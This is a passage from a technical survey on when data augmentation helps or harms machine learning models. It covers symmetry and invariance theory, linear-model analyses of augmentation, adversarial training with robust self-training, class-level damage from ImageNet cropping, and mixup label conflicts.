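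No rule for breaking ties solves the problem either. Suppose instead that the natural examples are −1 and −2, again labelled 0. The augmented set is the same as before, but now "1 if x is positive" is always right and the other hypothesis is always wrong. A learner that is given only the augmented set must behave the same way in both cases, so it can't do well in both. To choose correctly, it needs information about which examples are original.

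The same thing happens when no hypothesis is perfect. If a tenth of the natural examples are x = −3, labelled 0, and the rest are x = 1 and x = 2, the error of "1 if x is negative" rises to 10% and the other hypothesis's error falls to 90%. On the augmented data, both errors are still 50%.

One way to use the information about which examples are original is to give them more weight. With one flipped copy for every two originals, the better hypothesis has an error of 33% on the mixture and the worse one 67%, so training chooses the better one. The clean finish proposed by He and co-authors also treats the original data differently from the strongly augmented data, though it keeps flips and crops. Shao and colleagues give learners for the relaxed setting that are optimal up to logarithmic factors, and all of them separate original from transformed examples. One adaptive version performs close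 to optimally in both realisable settings without requiring the setting to be specified.

The paper also describes a version of the sign-flip problem with pictures of birds. In natural pictures, land birds appear on land and water birds on water, and the transformation swaps the background. If the learner has only two hypotheses to choose from and both depend only on the background, one labelled picture is enough to find the right one without augmentation. With augmentation, both hypotheses have the same error on the training data, and the learner keeps making mistakes on pictures it hasn't seen. Augmentation is harmful here only because the target distribution pairs birds with backgrounds in the same way as the original training data. If water birds later appeared on land, the hypothesis chosen without augmentation would mislabel them.

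In both examples the harm depends on a hypothesis class that is too small. Adding the hypothesis "always 0" to the sign-flip problem would make it invariantly realisable, and training with augmentation would then select that perfect hypothesis. A large network can usually fit both its training images and their transformed copies, so an exact tie of this kind is less likely. Correctly labelled examples can still harm a flexible model by changing which function it learns among the many that fit the data.

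Shao and colleagues point out that the theory assumes every input has one definite label, which excludes a blurred picture that is equally likely to show a car or a tree. They also note that it is still an open question how to state guarantees for augmentation with transformations that don't form a group.

### What a stronger transformation costs

The PAC results treat a rotation by one degree and a rotation by 180 degrees alike. The information-theoretic bound of Bouyahia and colleagues takes the strength of a transformation into account. It applies to m real examples with n random transformations each. For error rates, the expected difference between the risk under P and the error on the augmented training set is at most half the sum of three terms:

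1. √(2·KL(P‖G)), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and G is the distribution of transformed examples.
2. √(2·I(S; W)/m), where I(S; W) is the mutual information between the training set S and the trained parameters W, computed for training with the orbit-averaged loss.
3. The average over the training examples of √(2·I(E; W)/n), where I(E; W) is the mutual information between the random transformations E and the trained parameters, given the example.

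Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. Under exact symmetry, G equals P, so the distance term is zero. If the program applies every transformation in the group to every example, the term for the random transformations is also zero. The result then reduces to a standard bound for training with the orbit-averaged loss. Bouyahia and colleagues also prove that, for a symmetric distribution, orbit averaging never increases the information the model retains about an individual example.

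The group diameter, Δ, measures the strength of the augmentation. A random transformation moves each input by some average distance, and Δ is the largest of these averages over all inputs. If the density of the data changes along an orbit at a rate of at most L, and the density of the augmented data is never below c, then KL(P‖G) ≤ LΔ/c. The distance term therefore grows no faster than the square root of the diameter. Nobody knows L or c for photographs, so for them the bound shows how the distance term can grow but doesn't give its value.

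Bouyahia and colleagues can calculate all the bound's terms for the simple case of estimating the mean of bell-shaped data with standard deviation s after adding noise with standard deviation t. They cap the loss. In one dimension, the noise adds about 0.35% of the maximum loss to the distance part of the bound when t = s/10, and 22% when t = s. This contribution grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. With 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a standard handwritten digit image, the contributions are about 10% and 615%, so the bound is vacuous for the stronger noise. Stronger noise also makes the model depend more on the particular noise values drawn, though less on each example.

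Bouyahia and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on two sets of small images, MNIST for handwritten digits and FashionMNIST for clothing. They trained it for 20 passes through the data, with ten transformed versions of each image. At strength 1, a transformation could rotate an image by up to 10 degrees, and greater strengths allowed larger rotations and shifts. The estimated bound rose with the strength of the transformations and closely followed the measured gap between training and test performance.

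These results are stronger evidence for the harm in the trade-off than for the benefit. The paper concludes that moderate augmentation reduces the information retained about the training images, but it also describes both information terms as relatively stable across strengths and says the distance term dominates the total. The plotted values are also not guaranteed to be upper bounds, because the researchers estimated mutual information with a neural network that approximates it from below, and the divergence with a classifier trained to tell original images from transformed ones.

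### Augmentation compared with built-in symmetry

A designer can build a symmetry into a network instead of teaching it through examples. A simple way is to run the network on every transformed copy of an input and average the outputs, both in training and in use. The averaged output is then exactly the same for every input in an orbit. Equivariant networks are more specialised designs whose internal features change in a predictable way when the input is transformed.

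Averaging can also improve a network that is already trained. Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that, if the distribution is symmetric and the loss is convex, averaging the outputs over each orbit never raises the risk. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a photograph and 0.6 on its mirror image, and both are equally common. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.308. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.75, which lowers the average loss to 0.288, the loss on each image.

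Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, compared the approaches on an artificial task. The inputs were points on a ring, and the two labels alternated around it so that rotating a point by 360/n degrees left its label unchanged, where n, the number of rotations, ranged from 1 to 12. Every version of the network had 1,185 parameters, and Adly recorded how many examples each needed to reach 80% accuracy.

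Theory for simpler models predicts that built-in symmetry divides the number of examples needed by the size of the symmetry group, so each doubling of the group should halve the data needed relative to an ordinary network. Adly's main estimate was a reduction by a factor of about 2.4 per doubling. However, the more cautious confidence interval included no reduction, and a repeat with more closely spaced training-set sizes gave a result in the opposite direction. Adly chose this measure after seeing the first results and calls the study exploratory.

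The clearest finding was that a network with the wrong symmetry built in did worse than a network with no built-in symmetry. The network with the wrong symmetry averaged over rotations at 0.7 times the correct spacing, such as 63 degrees instead of 90.

In the same study, a network trained on rotated copies but tested on single inputs did not reach 80% accuracy in cases where the symmetric network did. When it also averaged over the rotations at test time, it matched the symmetric network exactly. This match is weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, because Adly's augmented network averaged its outputs over all n copies before computing the training loss, which is the same calculation the symmetric network performs. Ordinary augmentation computes a loss for each copy separately, which pushes the network to be right on every copy, not only on average.

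When a symmetry is exact, there are theoretical reasons to prefer building it into the model. Adly cites a theorem by Elesedy and Zaidi that equivariant models generalise strictly better than models without the symmetry. Chen and colleagues likewise found that restricting a model to symmetric parameter settings can use data more efficiently than augmentation, although the best such setting may be much harder to compute.

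Experiments on real tasks have given mixed results. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons. One found no advantage for equivariant networks in image classification. In another, on labelling the regions of spherical images, equivariant networks clearly outperformed ordinary networks trained with augmentation. Larger ordinary networks and more data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

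Bouyahia and colleagues note that equivariant designs are specific to a task and take a lot of compute to run, and that recent systems for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, including AlphaFold 3, have used augmentation instead. Even though designers know in advance that rotation is an exact symmetry of a molecule, they could still choose augmentation, which was easier to scale.

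## How correctly labelled examples can still raise the error

Many settings of a large network's parameters fit its training set perfectly, and the training method determines which one training reaches. Adding a correctly labelled example can rule out that setting, and the one that training reaches instead can have a higher error on new data.

### Which perfect fit a model ends up with

A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than its training data can determine. The simplest case is a linear model, which predicts y = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d from d features. With fewer than d examples, infinitely many parameter vectors θ can fit all of them exactly. According to *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026), a common rule is to choose the vector with the smallest norm, which usually means the smallest sum of squared parameters.

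Gradient descent on the squared error automatically reaches the fit with the smallest norm if it starts from zero. Each step changes the parameters by a combination of the training inputs, so they never move in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs.

A preference for some fits over others is called an inductive bias, and a preference for small parameters is often a good one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes conditions on the data under which the minimum-norm fit has nearly the lowest error possible.

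### One added parcel

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a three-parameter example to show how this preference can cause a correctly labelled data point to make a model worse. A courier's prices illustrate this.

The courier charges for weight and distance but not for size. We measure weight, size, distance and price as differences from their averages, in units chosen so that one extra unit of weight or distance adds £1. The true parameters for weight, size and distance are then (1, 0, 1). The training set contains one real parcel. It has average weight and size, travels one unit further than average and costs £1 more. The minimum-norm fit is (0, 0, 1). Its distance parameter is correct, and its predictions don't depend on weight or size.

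Someone now adds a parcel that travels the average distance but is one unit heavier and one unit larger than average. Its correct label is £1 above the average cost, the same as the real parcel's. The new fit must also satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and the smallest solution divides the £1 equally between weight and size, giving (½, ½, 1).

Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average squares of weight and size among real parcels, and suppose that weight, size and distance are uncorrelated. Both fits are right about distance, so the expected squared error is

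λ₁(θ₁ − 1)² + λ₂θ₂².

The error is λ₁ without the added parcel and (λ₁ + λ₂)/4 with it, so adding the parcel raises the error whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. If λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, the error falls from 1 to 0.75. If λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, it rises from 1 to 2.75.

In the plane with axes θ₁ and θ₂, the true parameters are at (1, 0) and the original fit is at (0, 0). The added parcel forces the fit onto the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, whose nearest point to the origin is (½, ½). This new fit is closer to the true parameters, at a distance of 0.71 instead of 1, but its size parameter θ₂, which was correct before, is now wrong. When real parcels vary greatly in size, this new error raises the risk more than the improvement in the weight parameter θ₁ lowers it. Unlike the norm, which weights every direction equally, the risk weights each direction by how much real inputs vary along it.

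The result also depends on the true prices. If a unit of size cost between a third and three times as much as a unit of weight, the added parcel would reduce the error in both parameters, whatever λ₁ and λ₂ were.

### The benefit and the cross term

The theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues applies to any number of features and added examples if the true function is linear and the labels contain no noise. Let θ* be the true parameters and Σ the matrix of average products of pairs of features, which is their covariance matrix when the features are centred. The risk of a fit θ is (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*).

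The original fit lacks the part of θ* that is perpendicular to all the real training inputs. Divide this missing part into v, which the added examples supply, and w, which is still missing afterwards. The risk is (v + w)ᵀΣ(v + w) before augmentation and wᵀΣw after it. Therefore

risk without augmentation − risk with augmentation = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term is the benefit of learning v, and it is never negative. The cross term can be negative, because the errors from missing v may have been cancelling some of the errors from missing w. For the parcels, v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0). Their sum is (1, 0, 0), so their errors about size cancel. Once the fit has learned v, the size error in w is no longer cancelled. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the benefit is 2.75 and the cross term is −4.5, so the risk rises by 1.75.

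Raghunathan and colleagues prove that each of three conditions makes augmentation safe, in the sense that it can't raise the risk:

1. Σ is the identity matrix, so real inputs vary equally in every direction. Since v and w are perpendicular, the cross term is then zero.
2. The real and added examples together span the whole input space, which leaves nothing missing. A second added parcel, heavier than average but smaller, would achieve this for the courier.
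3. There is a single added example, and the part of it that is perpendicular to the real inputs is an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that Σ stretches without turning. A heavier parcel of average size would qualify.

None of these conditions involves θ*, so someone using a linear model could check them after estimating Σ from unlabelled inputs. Raw photographs fail the first condition because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. When the new direction mixes eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, the added example always raises the error for some true function.

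No single added example can raise the risk if the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at most twice the smallest and the missing part of θ* is an eigenvector of Σ. This is why λ₂ = 2 was harmless.

### The staircase

A second example from the same paper shows that locally correct examples can spoil a model's overall shape. The true function is a staircase that rounds its input down to a whole number. Nearly all real inputs are exact whole numbers, and a few are slightly above a whole number. The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and training picks the curve with the least overall bending among those that fit the data.

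Suppose the stairs run from 0 to 9 and the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The least-bent curve through these points is a straight line, which matches the stairs at every whole number up to 9 but is slightly off just above each one.

Augmentation now adds, for every training input, all the inputs slightly above it, with the same label. The labels are correct, but the curve must now be flat just above 4. It bends least after that by staying flat, so it predicts 4 for the inputs 5 to 9. Its errors there are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, an average squared error of 11. The straight line had no error on these inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues construct a family of such staircases in which the ratio of the risk with augmentation to the risk without it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of stairs.

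Augmentation can raise the risk by a large amount only if the true function is more complex, as measured by the norm, than the model fitted without augmentation. The staircase meets this requirement because a straight line captures most of it. An earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), varied the amount of data and the shape of the function, this time with noisy labels. With few training examples, fitting the neighbours of each point gave a higher error than plain training, whether the method used the worst neighbour or a random one. With many examples, training on the worst neighbours gave a lower error than plain training because the training set covered all the stairs. When the true function was flat, training on the worst neighbours gave a lower error even with few examples.

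### Pulling the model back with unlabelled data

The network experiments in both papers use adversarial training, which trains a classifier on slightly altered images chosen because they fool it. The alterations are too small to change what a person sees, so the original labels remain correct. In the 2019 paper, adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

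The network classified every training image correctly, altered or not, so it probably didn't lose accuracy because it was too inflexible to fit both kinds. The loss also shrank as the training set grew, as it did for the staircase. On MNIST's handwritten digits, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images, most of all when training data were scarce.

The remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues analyse is robust self-training. Several groups of researchers, one of which included Raghunathan and two of her co-authors, had proposed it in 2019 as a defence against attacks. It has two steps:

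1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the labelled data, and use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a second model on both sets, with the altered examples included.

The second model must fit the real labels and make the same prediction for an altered input as for the original. Among such models, the method favours one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are close to the first model's. Unlabelled inputs vary as real inputs do, so this measure of closeness weights each direction as the risk does.

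In the linear, noise-free case with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's risk is never higher than the first's. When the risk defines distance, the second model is the closest to the first among all models that satisfy the constraints. The true model also satisfies them, so moving from the first model to the second can't increase the distance to the true model.

For the courier, this means choosing the point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 that minimises λ₁θ₁² + λ₂θ₂². With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, that point is θ₁ = 10/11 and θ₂ = 1/11, which is much closer to the truth.

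| Squared error on parcels, with λ₁ = 1 | λ₂ = 2 | λ₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No added parcel | 1 | 1 |
| Added parcel, minimum norm | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Added parcel, robust self-training | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. TRADES, in the lower half of the table, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions for an image and for its altered copy.

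| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Plain, with self-labelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Consistency on unlabelled images only | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. It was still 4.6 points less accurate than the plain model that used the same extra images, which is the fairest comparison. The linear theorem implies no gap, so it only partly describes the network.

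The method in the sixth row used the same unlabelled images without the first model's labels, and only trained the model to treat an image and its altered copy alike. It did no better on ordinary images than TRADES. The improvement therefore seems to come not only from the additional images but also from training the model towards the plain model's predictions, as the theory implies.

### Augmentation as a penalty on the parameters

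Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, study linear models whose training program transforms the inputs afresh at every step. They allow noise in the labels and transformations that change the data greatly. Suppose the transformed copies of each input average out to the input itself. For a squared loss, the augmented training loss is then exactly

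(average squared error on the original inputs) + θᵀCθ,

where C is the average covariance of the transformed copies around their originals. Augmentation thus has the same effect as a penalty on the parameters, and a parameter's penalty is larger the more the augmentation disturbs its feature.

Adding independent noise of variance t² to every feature gives the penalty t²‖θ‖², as in ridge regression. Random masking sets each feature to zero with probability β and divides the rest by 1 − β to keep the average unchanged. The resulting penalty multiplies θⱼ² by β/(1 − β) times the average square of feature j, so the weights on features that vary more are penalised more.

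These penalties affect both the variance, which is the error due to the particular noise in the training labels, and the bias, which is the error that would remain after averaging over that noise. Lin and colleagues conclude that random augmentation of this kind reduces the variance but can raise the bias by more than the variance falls.

Masking can raise the error because it gives the same fit as ridge regression on data in which every feature has been rescaled to the same variance. In many high-dimensional problems, a few directions with large variance carry most of the signal, and a model can learn them from few examples. After rescaling, these directions stand out no more than thousands of irrelevant ones, so the model can no longer learn them from so few examples.

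For n examples and d features, the bound of Lin and colleagues on the bias is, up to constant factors, at most the following fraction of the signal:

(ψn + d)² / (n² + (ψn + d)²), with ψ = β/(1 − β).

Masking a tenth of the features makes ψ one ninth. The fraction is then about 4% with 1,000 examples and 100 features, but 99% with 100 examples and 1,000 features, so the damage is greatest for heavily overparameterised models. In simulations with only twice as many features as examples, masking, noise and random rotation all lowered the error.

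Masking does less harm when it spares the features that carry the signal. In a simulation where only one of 128 features mattered, masking that feature less often than the others reduced the bias. To do this, a practitioner has to know which features matter.

Very weak masking still changes the fit. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, but its relative weights on the parameters stay the same. Among all perfect fits, training then selects the one whose parameters are smallest when weighted by the variances of their features. With uncorrelated features and enough data, this is nearly the weighting in the risk, so the first safe condition of Raghunathan and colleagues nearly holds, and further correctly labelled examples should do little harm. However, this is only relative to the same method without those examples, which may already have a high bias according to Lin and colleagues' analysis.

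### A fixed number of copies

Some programs instead make k altered copies of each example once, before training. Huang and colleagues show that this can fail in another way, even if someone who knows the true function corrects each copy's label to match its altered input. The only error left in the label is then the noise from the original example.

Without augmentation, the error of the minimum-norm fit rises steeply when the number of features is close to the number of examples. At that point the model can only just fit the examples, and reproducing all the noise in their labels can require very large parameters. In a simulation with 200 examples and five noisy copies of each, augmentation reduced this peak to a small bump near 200 features. But a new peak, where the error in theory grows without limit, appeared near 1,000 features, the number of copies in the training set.

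Lin and colleagues found the same shift in a simulation with 128 features, where k copies moved the peak to about 128/k examples. In both analyses, using fresh transformations at every step removed the peak. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, adding a ridge penalty to the fixed copies also removed it.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that the risk of augmented linear regression can diverge even when the input distribution is perfectly symmetric. This happens when the number of features that the symmetry leaves unchanged equals the number of examples. Orbit averaging removes the part of the noise that isn't symmetric, but the symmetric part can still make the fit unstable.

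### From regression to decision boundaries

A classifier only needs to put each input on the correct side of its boundary, so it can tolerate errors that would ruin a numerical prediction. Suppose the courier only wants to know whether a parcel costs more than average, and uses the sign of the predicted difference. If the three quantities have bell-shaped distributions and distance has an average square of 1, the original fit misclassifies 25% of parcels. With the added parcel, the error rate is 20% for λ₂ = 2 and 32% for λ₂ = 10. The correct label still moves the decision boundary to a worse place at λ₂ = 10, but the error rate rises proportionally less than the squared error, which nearly triples. The added parcel starts to increase the error rate at λ₂ = 4, compared with λ₂ = 3 for the squared error.

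Lin and colleagues give a general reason for the difference. If an augmentation doubles every input but keeps the labels, the trained parameters are half as large. Every numerical prediction for a real input is then half what it should be, but its sign is unchanged.

They study two-class problems in which a single feature determines the true label. Let S be the strength with which the fit reproduces that feature, where 1 is perfect, and N the typical size of the contribution from all other features. For bell-shaped data, the error rate is

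½ − arctan(S/N)/π.

A fit with S = 0.1 and N = 0.02 predicts the signal's numerical value poorly, with a squared error 81% as large as that of always predicting zero, but as a classifier it is wrong only 6% of the time. Classification error depends on the ratio of S to N, so an augmentation that shrinks both by the same factor does not harm classification.

Lin and colleagues also prove that a systematic shift in the inputs affects their bound on classification error only through the covariance if the augmentation leaves the sign of the decisive feature unchanged on average and alters that feature independently of the others. For regression, the same kind of shift adds a separate penalty to the bound.

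### How much of this applies to deep networks

The theorems in this section are about models that are linear in their parameters, and nearly all assume a squared loss. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) warns that such results may not carry over to nonlinear models in general. The results apply best to very wide networks whose parameters move little during training, because a linear model approximates these networks well. They are also relevant when someone retrains only the last layer of an existing network. Lin and colleagues suspect that the loss of useful structure under masking may be specific to high-dimensional linear models.

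The 2026 analysis by Morisset and colleagues is the most recent test of that suspicion. They train only the last layer of a network, and the network's features need not be the ones that generate the true labels. Augmentation acts as the same kind of penalty in their formula as in Lin and colleagues' analysis. But in their simulations, stronger augmentation did not always raise the bias. The usual intuition that it does comes from models that have the right features. Since a practical model's features are rarely exactly right, the linear theory may overstate how often augmentation raises the bias.

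The CIFAR-10 experiments support this mechanism for networks trained in full, but don't prove it. The harm shrank with more data and with a pull towards the plain model, as the linear theory predicts, but nobody can calculate v and w for such a network to confirm that the cross term caused the harm. The harm also depended on the type of augmentation. When Raghunathan and colleagues used rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts instead of pixel attacks, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 94.6% to 95.1% with random transformations and to 95.0% with the worst of ten. Robust self-training raised both figures to 95.8%.

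## When generated examples overlap another class

Generated examples can harm a model even when their labels are correct, but the harm is more direct when an example keeps its old label and looks like a member of another class. For example, an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. If it is still labelled 6, training on it can move the decision boundary into the region of the 9s.

### A car cropped to its wheel

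Random resized crop is a standard augmentation for training image classifiers on ImageNet. It cuts a rectangle from a random position in each photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of the picture with an aspect ratio between 3:4 and 4:3, and rescales it to the network's input size. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, found that this raised the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, from 63.5% to 70.1%. Random shifts of up to 30% were enough to reach 69.1%, so most of the gain came from moving the object around the frame.

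A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, and wheels are a separate class. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, use this case to explain how cropping harms a class. As an invented example, suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs of cars and 1,000 of wheels. Sixty of the wheel photographs are close-ups that could equally be crops of a car, while no uncropped car photograph looks like that. Strong cropping produces 100 such close-ups from the car photographs and raises the number from 60 to 80 among the wheel photographs. Mild cropping of the car photographs produces only 20.

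| Cropping | Close-ups labelled "wheel" | Close-ups labelled "car" | Answer that fits the training set best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | "wheel" |
| Strong for both classes | 80 | 100 | "car" |
| Strong for cars, none for wheels | 60 | 100 | "car" |
| Mild for cars, strong for wheels | 80 | 20 | "wheel" |

With strong cropping for both classes, a classifier that can't tell the close-ups apart does best on the training set by labelling them all as cars. This lowers accuracy on uncropped photographs of wheels by 6 points and doesn't improve it on those of cars. Exempting the wheels from cropping makes the results slightly worse, because it removes correctly labelled close-ups and keeps the mislabelled ones.

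### Average gains and single-class losses

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured how cropping affects accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained ResNet-50 image classifiers with minimum crop sizes from 100% of the picture down to 8%, and averaged the results of 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy across classes rose as the minimum shrank, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

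One cause is that the same crop preserves the label for some classes but not others. Balestriero and co-authors showed cropped pictures to six trained networks. Some classes remained recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise once about half of it was missing. They also prove that if transformed copies don't keep their true label, a network that fits the augmented set perfectly has learned a function that differs from the true one.

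The losses depended on the network. With ResNet-50, a statistical test at the 95% level rejected the hypothesis that cropping had improved a class for 4.5% of classes. The figure was 1.0% with a small vision transformer and 0.1% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022. The damage could also carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new final layer to iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species. Accuracy on one species was 70% when the original training had not used cropping and 30% when it had.

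Class overlap doesn't explain all of this unevenness. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, can't create an overlap because it adds no examples. Yet for 30.3% of classes with ResNet-50, the same test rejected the hypothesis that weight decay helped.

### Photographs with more than one right answer

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows objects from several classes. Kirichenko and co-authors repeated the measurement with a second set of labels, proposed by large vision models and checked by people. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any of a photograph's plausible labels.

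Much of the damage disappeared with multiple labels. With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points of accuracy between their best cropping strength and the strongest one. With multiple labels, 37 did, and none lost more than 11 points. The 50 classes that lost most under the original labels fell by an average of 5 points with those labels and 1 point with multiple labels. "Barn spider" even had its highest accuracy at the strongest cropping.

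Many of the original losses therefore occurred because the network switched from one acceptable answer to another. ImageNet has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses", and 87% of the photographs that fit one label also fit the other. Strong cropping made the network answer "sunglasses" more often for both classes, so measured accuracy on "sunglass" fell even though most of the answers were acceptable.

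Even the count of 37 may be somewhat too high. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so a loss of 4 points amounts to only two photographs. The comparison also starts from the best of several measurements, so some loss is likely by chance.

Genuine mistakes remained, however. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions of the worst-affected classes under either set of labels, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable:

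- About 53% were between similar kinds of object, such as a frying pan and a wok.
- About 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. A crop can cut away the gown and leave a mortarboard labelled "academic gown". The network then tends to give that answer for a mortarboard on its own, which is wrong under any labelling.
- About 16% were between classes with nearly the same meaning.
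- About 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

Strong cropping was especially likely to harm classes with few photographs. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training examples than the rest, 21% were among the classes it harmed most. We would expect this from the wheel example, since a smaller class supplies fewer correct labels where the classes overlap.

### Which class to crop less

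Balestriero and co-authors tried not cropping the classes that suffer from it, but accuracy on those classes still fell as the cropping of the others became stronger. They suggested that augmenting most of the data biases the whole network, including its behaviour on classes without augmentation.

Kirichenko and co-authors tested a different explanation. If "wheel" loses accuracy because the network calls wheels cars, then the cropping to change is that of "car" images. They picked the 50 classes whose labels the network wrongly gave to other images more often under strong cropping, with the largest increases. For each one, they chose the cropping strength that minimised the total of these errors and the class's own images that the network missed. They kept the strongest cropping for all other classes.

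| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong everywhere | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild everywhere (at least 60% of the picture) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Weaker for 50 intruding classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Exempting the harmed classes from augmentation lowered their accuracy by another 11 points. Weakening the crops of the classes whose crops overlapped them raised the harmed classes' accuracy by about 2.4 points (the paper rounds this to 2.5) and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. With a small vision transformer, changing the augmentation of only 10 classes raised the harmed classes' accuracy by 3.2 points.

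These results support the overlap explanation, although the policy recovered less than half of the accuracy that the harmed classes would have gained from mild cropping of all images. The gain may also be slightly overstated, because the same validation photographs were used to choose the policy and to measure the reported accuracies. Using the method requires training networks at several cropping strengths and comparing their mistakes class by class.

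### Mixup and the point in the middle

Mixup can cause a similar conflict between two labels. Written out, its weighted average of two examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂,

where each label is a list of class probabilities. The program draws λ from the distribution Beta(α, α), which is uniform between 0 and 1 when α = 1. A small α gives values mostly near 0 or 1, and a large α gives values near ½. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that α between 0.1 and 0.4 lowered the error, while large values led to underfitting.

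If class A has one example at 0 on a line, class B has one at 1, and class C has one at 0.5, an equal mixture of A and B lands exactly on C, with the label "half A, half B". Suppose the program draws both members of each pair at random, and α is so large that λ is practically always ½. It draws C twice with probability 1/9, which gives a point at 0.5 labelled C. It draws A and B, in either order, with probability 2/9, which gives a point at 0.5 labelled "half A, half B". The three classes therefore have equal weight at 0.5, and the prediction with the lowest mixup loss there is one third for each, although the only real example at that point is a C.

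If C is less common, the best prediction at 0.5 gives it a lower probability than A or B. With 40% of the examples in A, 40% in B and 20% in C, that prediction is 4/9 for A, 4/9 for B and 1/9 for C.

With α = 1, the mixtures spread along the whole line and few land near the middle. If the classes are equally common, C has 78% of the label weight within 0.1 of the middle, so a model that averages over that stretch still classifies C correctly.

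Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, tested a harder version, with points at 0, 1 and 2 and the two outer points in the same class. By the same calculation, the outer class should get a probability of 2/3 at the middle point when α is very large. Their small network gave that class 16% at α = 1, 60% at α = 32 and 65% at α = 128, so it misclassified the middle training point at the two larger values.

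Neural networks are continuous functions, and in practice their output doesn't change sharply enough to be "C" at exactly 0.5 and something else immediately beside it. In principle, a function could do this, because a random λ is almost never exactly ½. Chidambaram and co-authors prove that the conflict can't arise for a finite training set if no example lies on a line between two others where at least one of the two is from a different class. The best mixup classifier is then right on every original example and continuous there.

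### How often mixtures collide with real examples

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, called this conflict manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid inputs. For example, a handwritten 1 blended with a 5 can look like an 8. They argued that intrusion causes underfitting, because no function can give one input two labels, and suspected that it was the main reason mixup is harmful when α is badly chosen.

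For standard image collections, later evidence counts against this. Chidambaram and co-authors trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with α = 1024, so that nearly every mixture was half and half. The networks' accuracy on the original training images was still within one percentage point of that of networks trained without mixup. In a sample of mixtures, none came close to a real image from a class that wasn't part of the mixture. A blend may look like an 8 to a person and still be far from every real 8 when compared pixel by pixel.

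*Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured the same thing inside a trained network, where each image is a list of features. On CIFAR-100, the distance between mixtures and the nearest uninvolved class was nearly the same for five varieties of mixup, ranging from 0.45 to 0.47. The paper suggests this is because real data fill only a tiny part of the space, so most mixtures land where there are no real examples.

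When data have few features, there is less empty space between classes, so a mixture of two examples is more likely to land in a third class. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, examined 38 datasets with at most 20 features and more than two classes. They discarded every mixture whose nearest real example belonged to neither of the classes being mixed. Accuracy rose by more than one point on 24 of the datasets and changed by less than one point on the other 14. On an artificial dataset of concentric circles, training with ordinary mixup was about 34 points less accurate than training without it.

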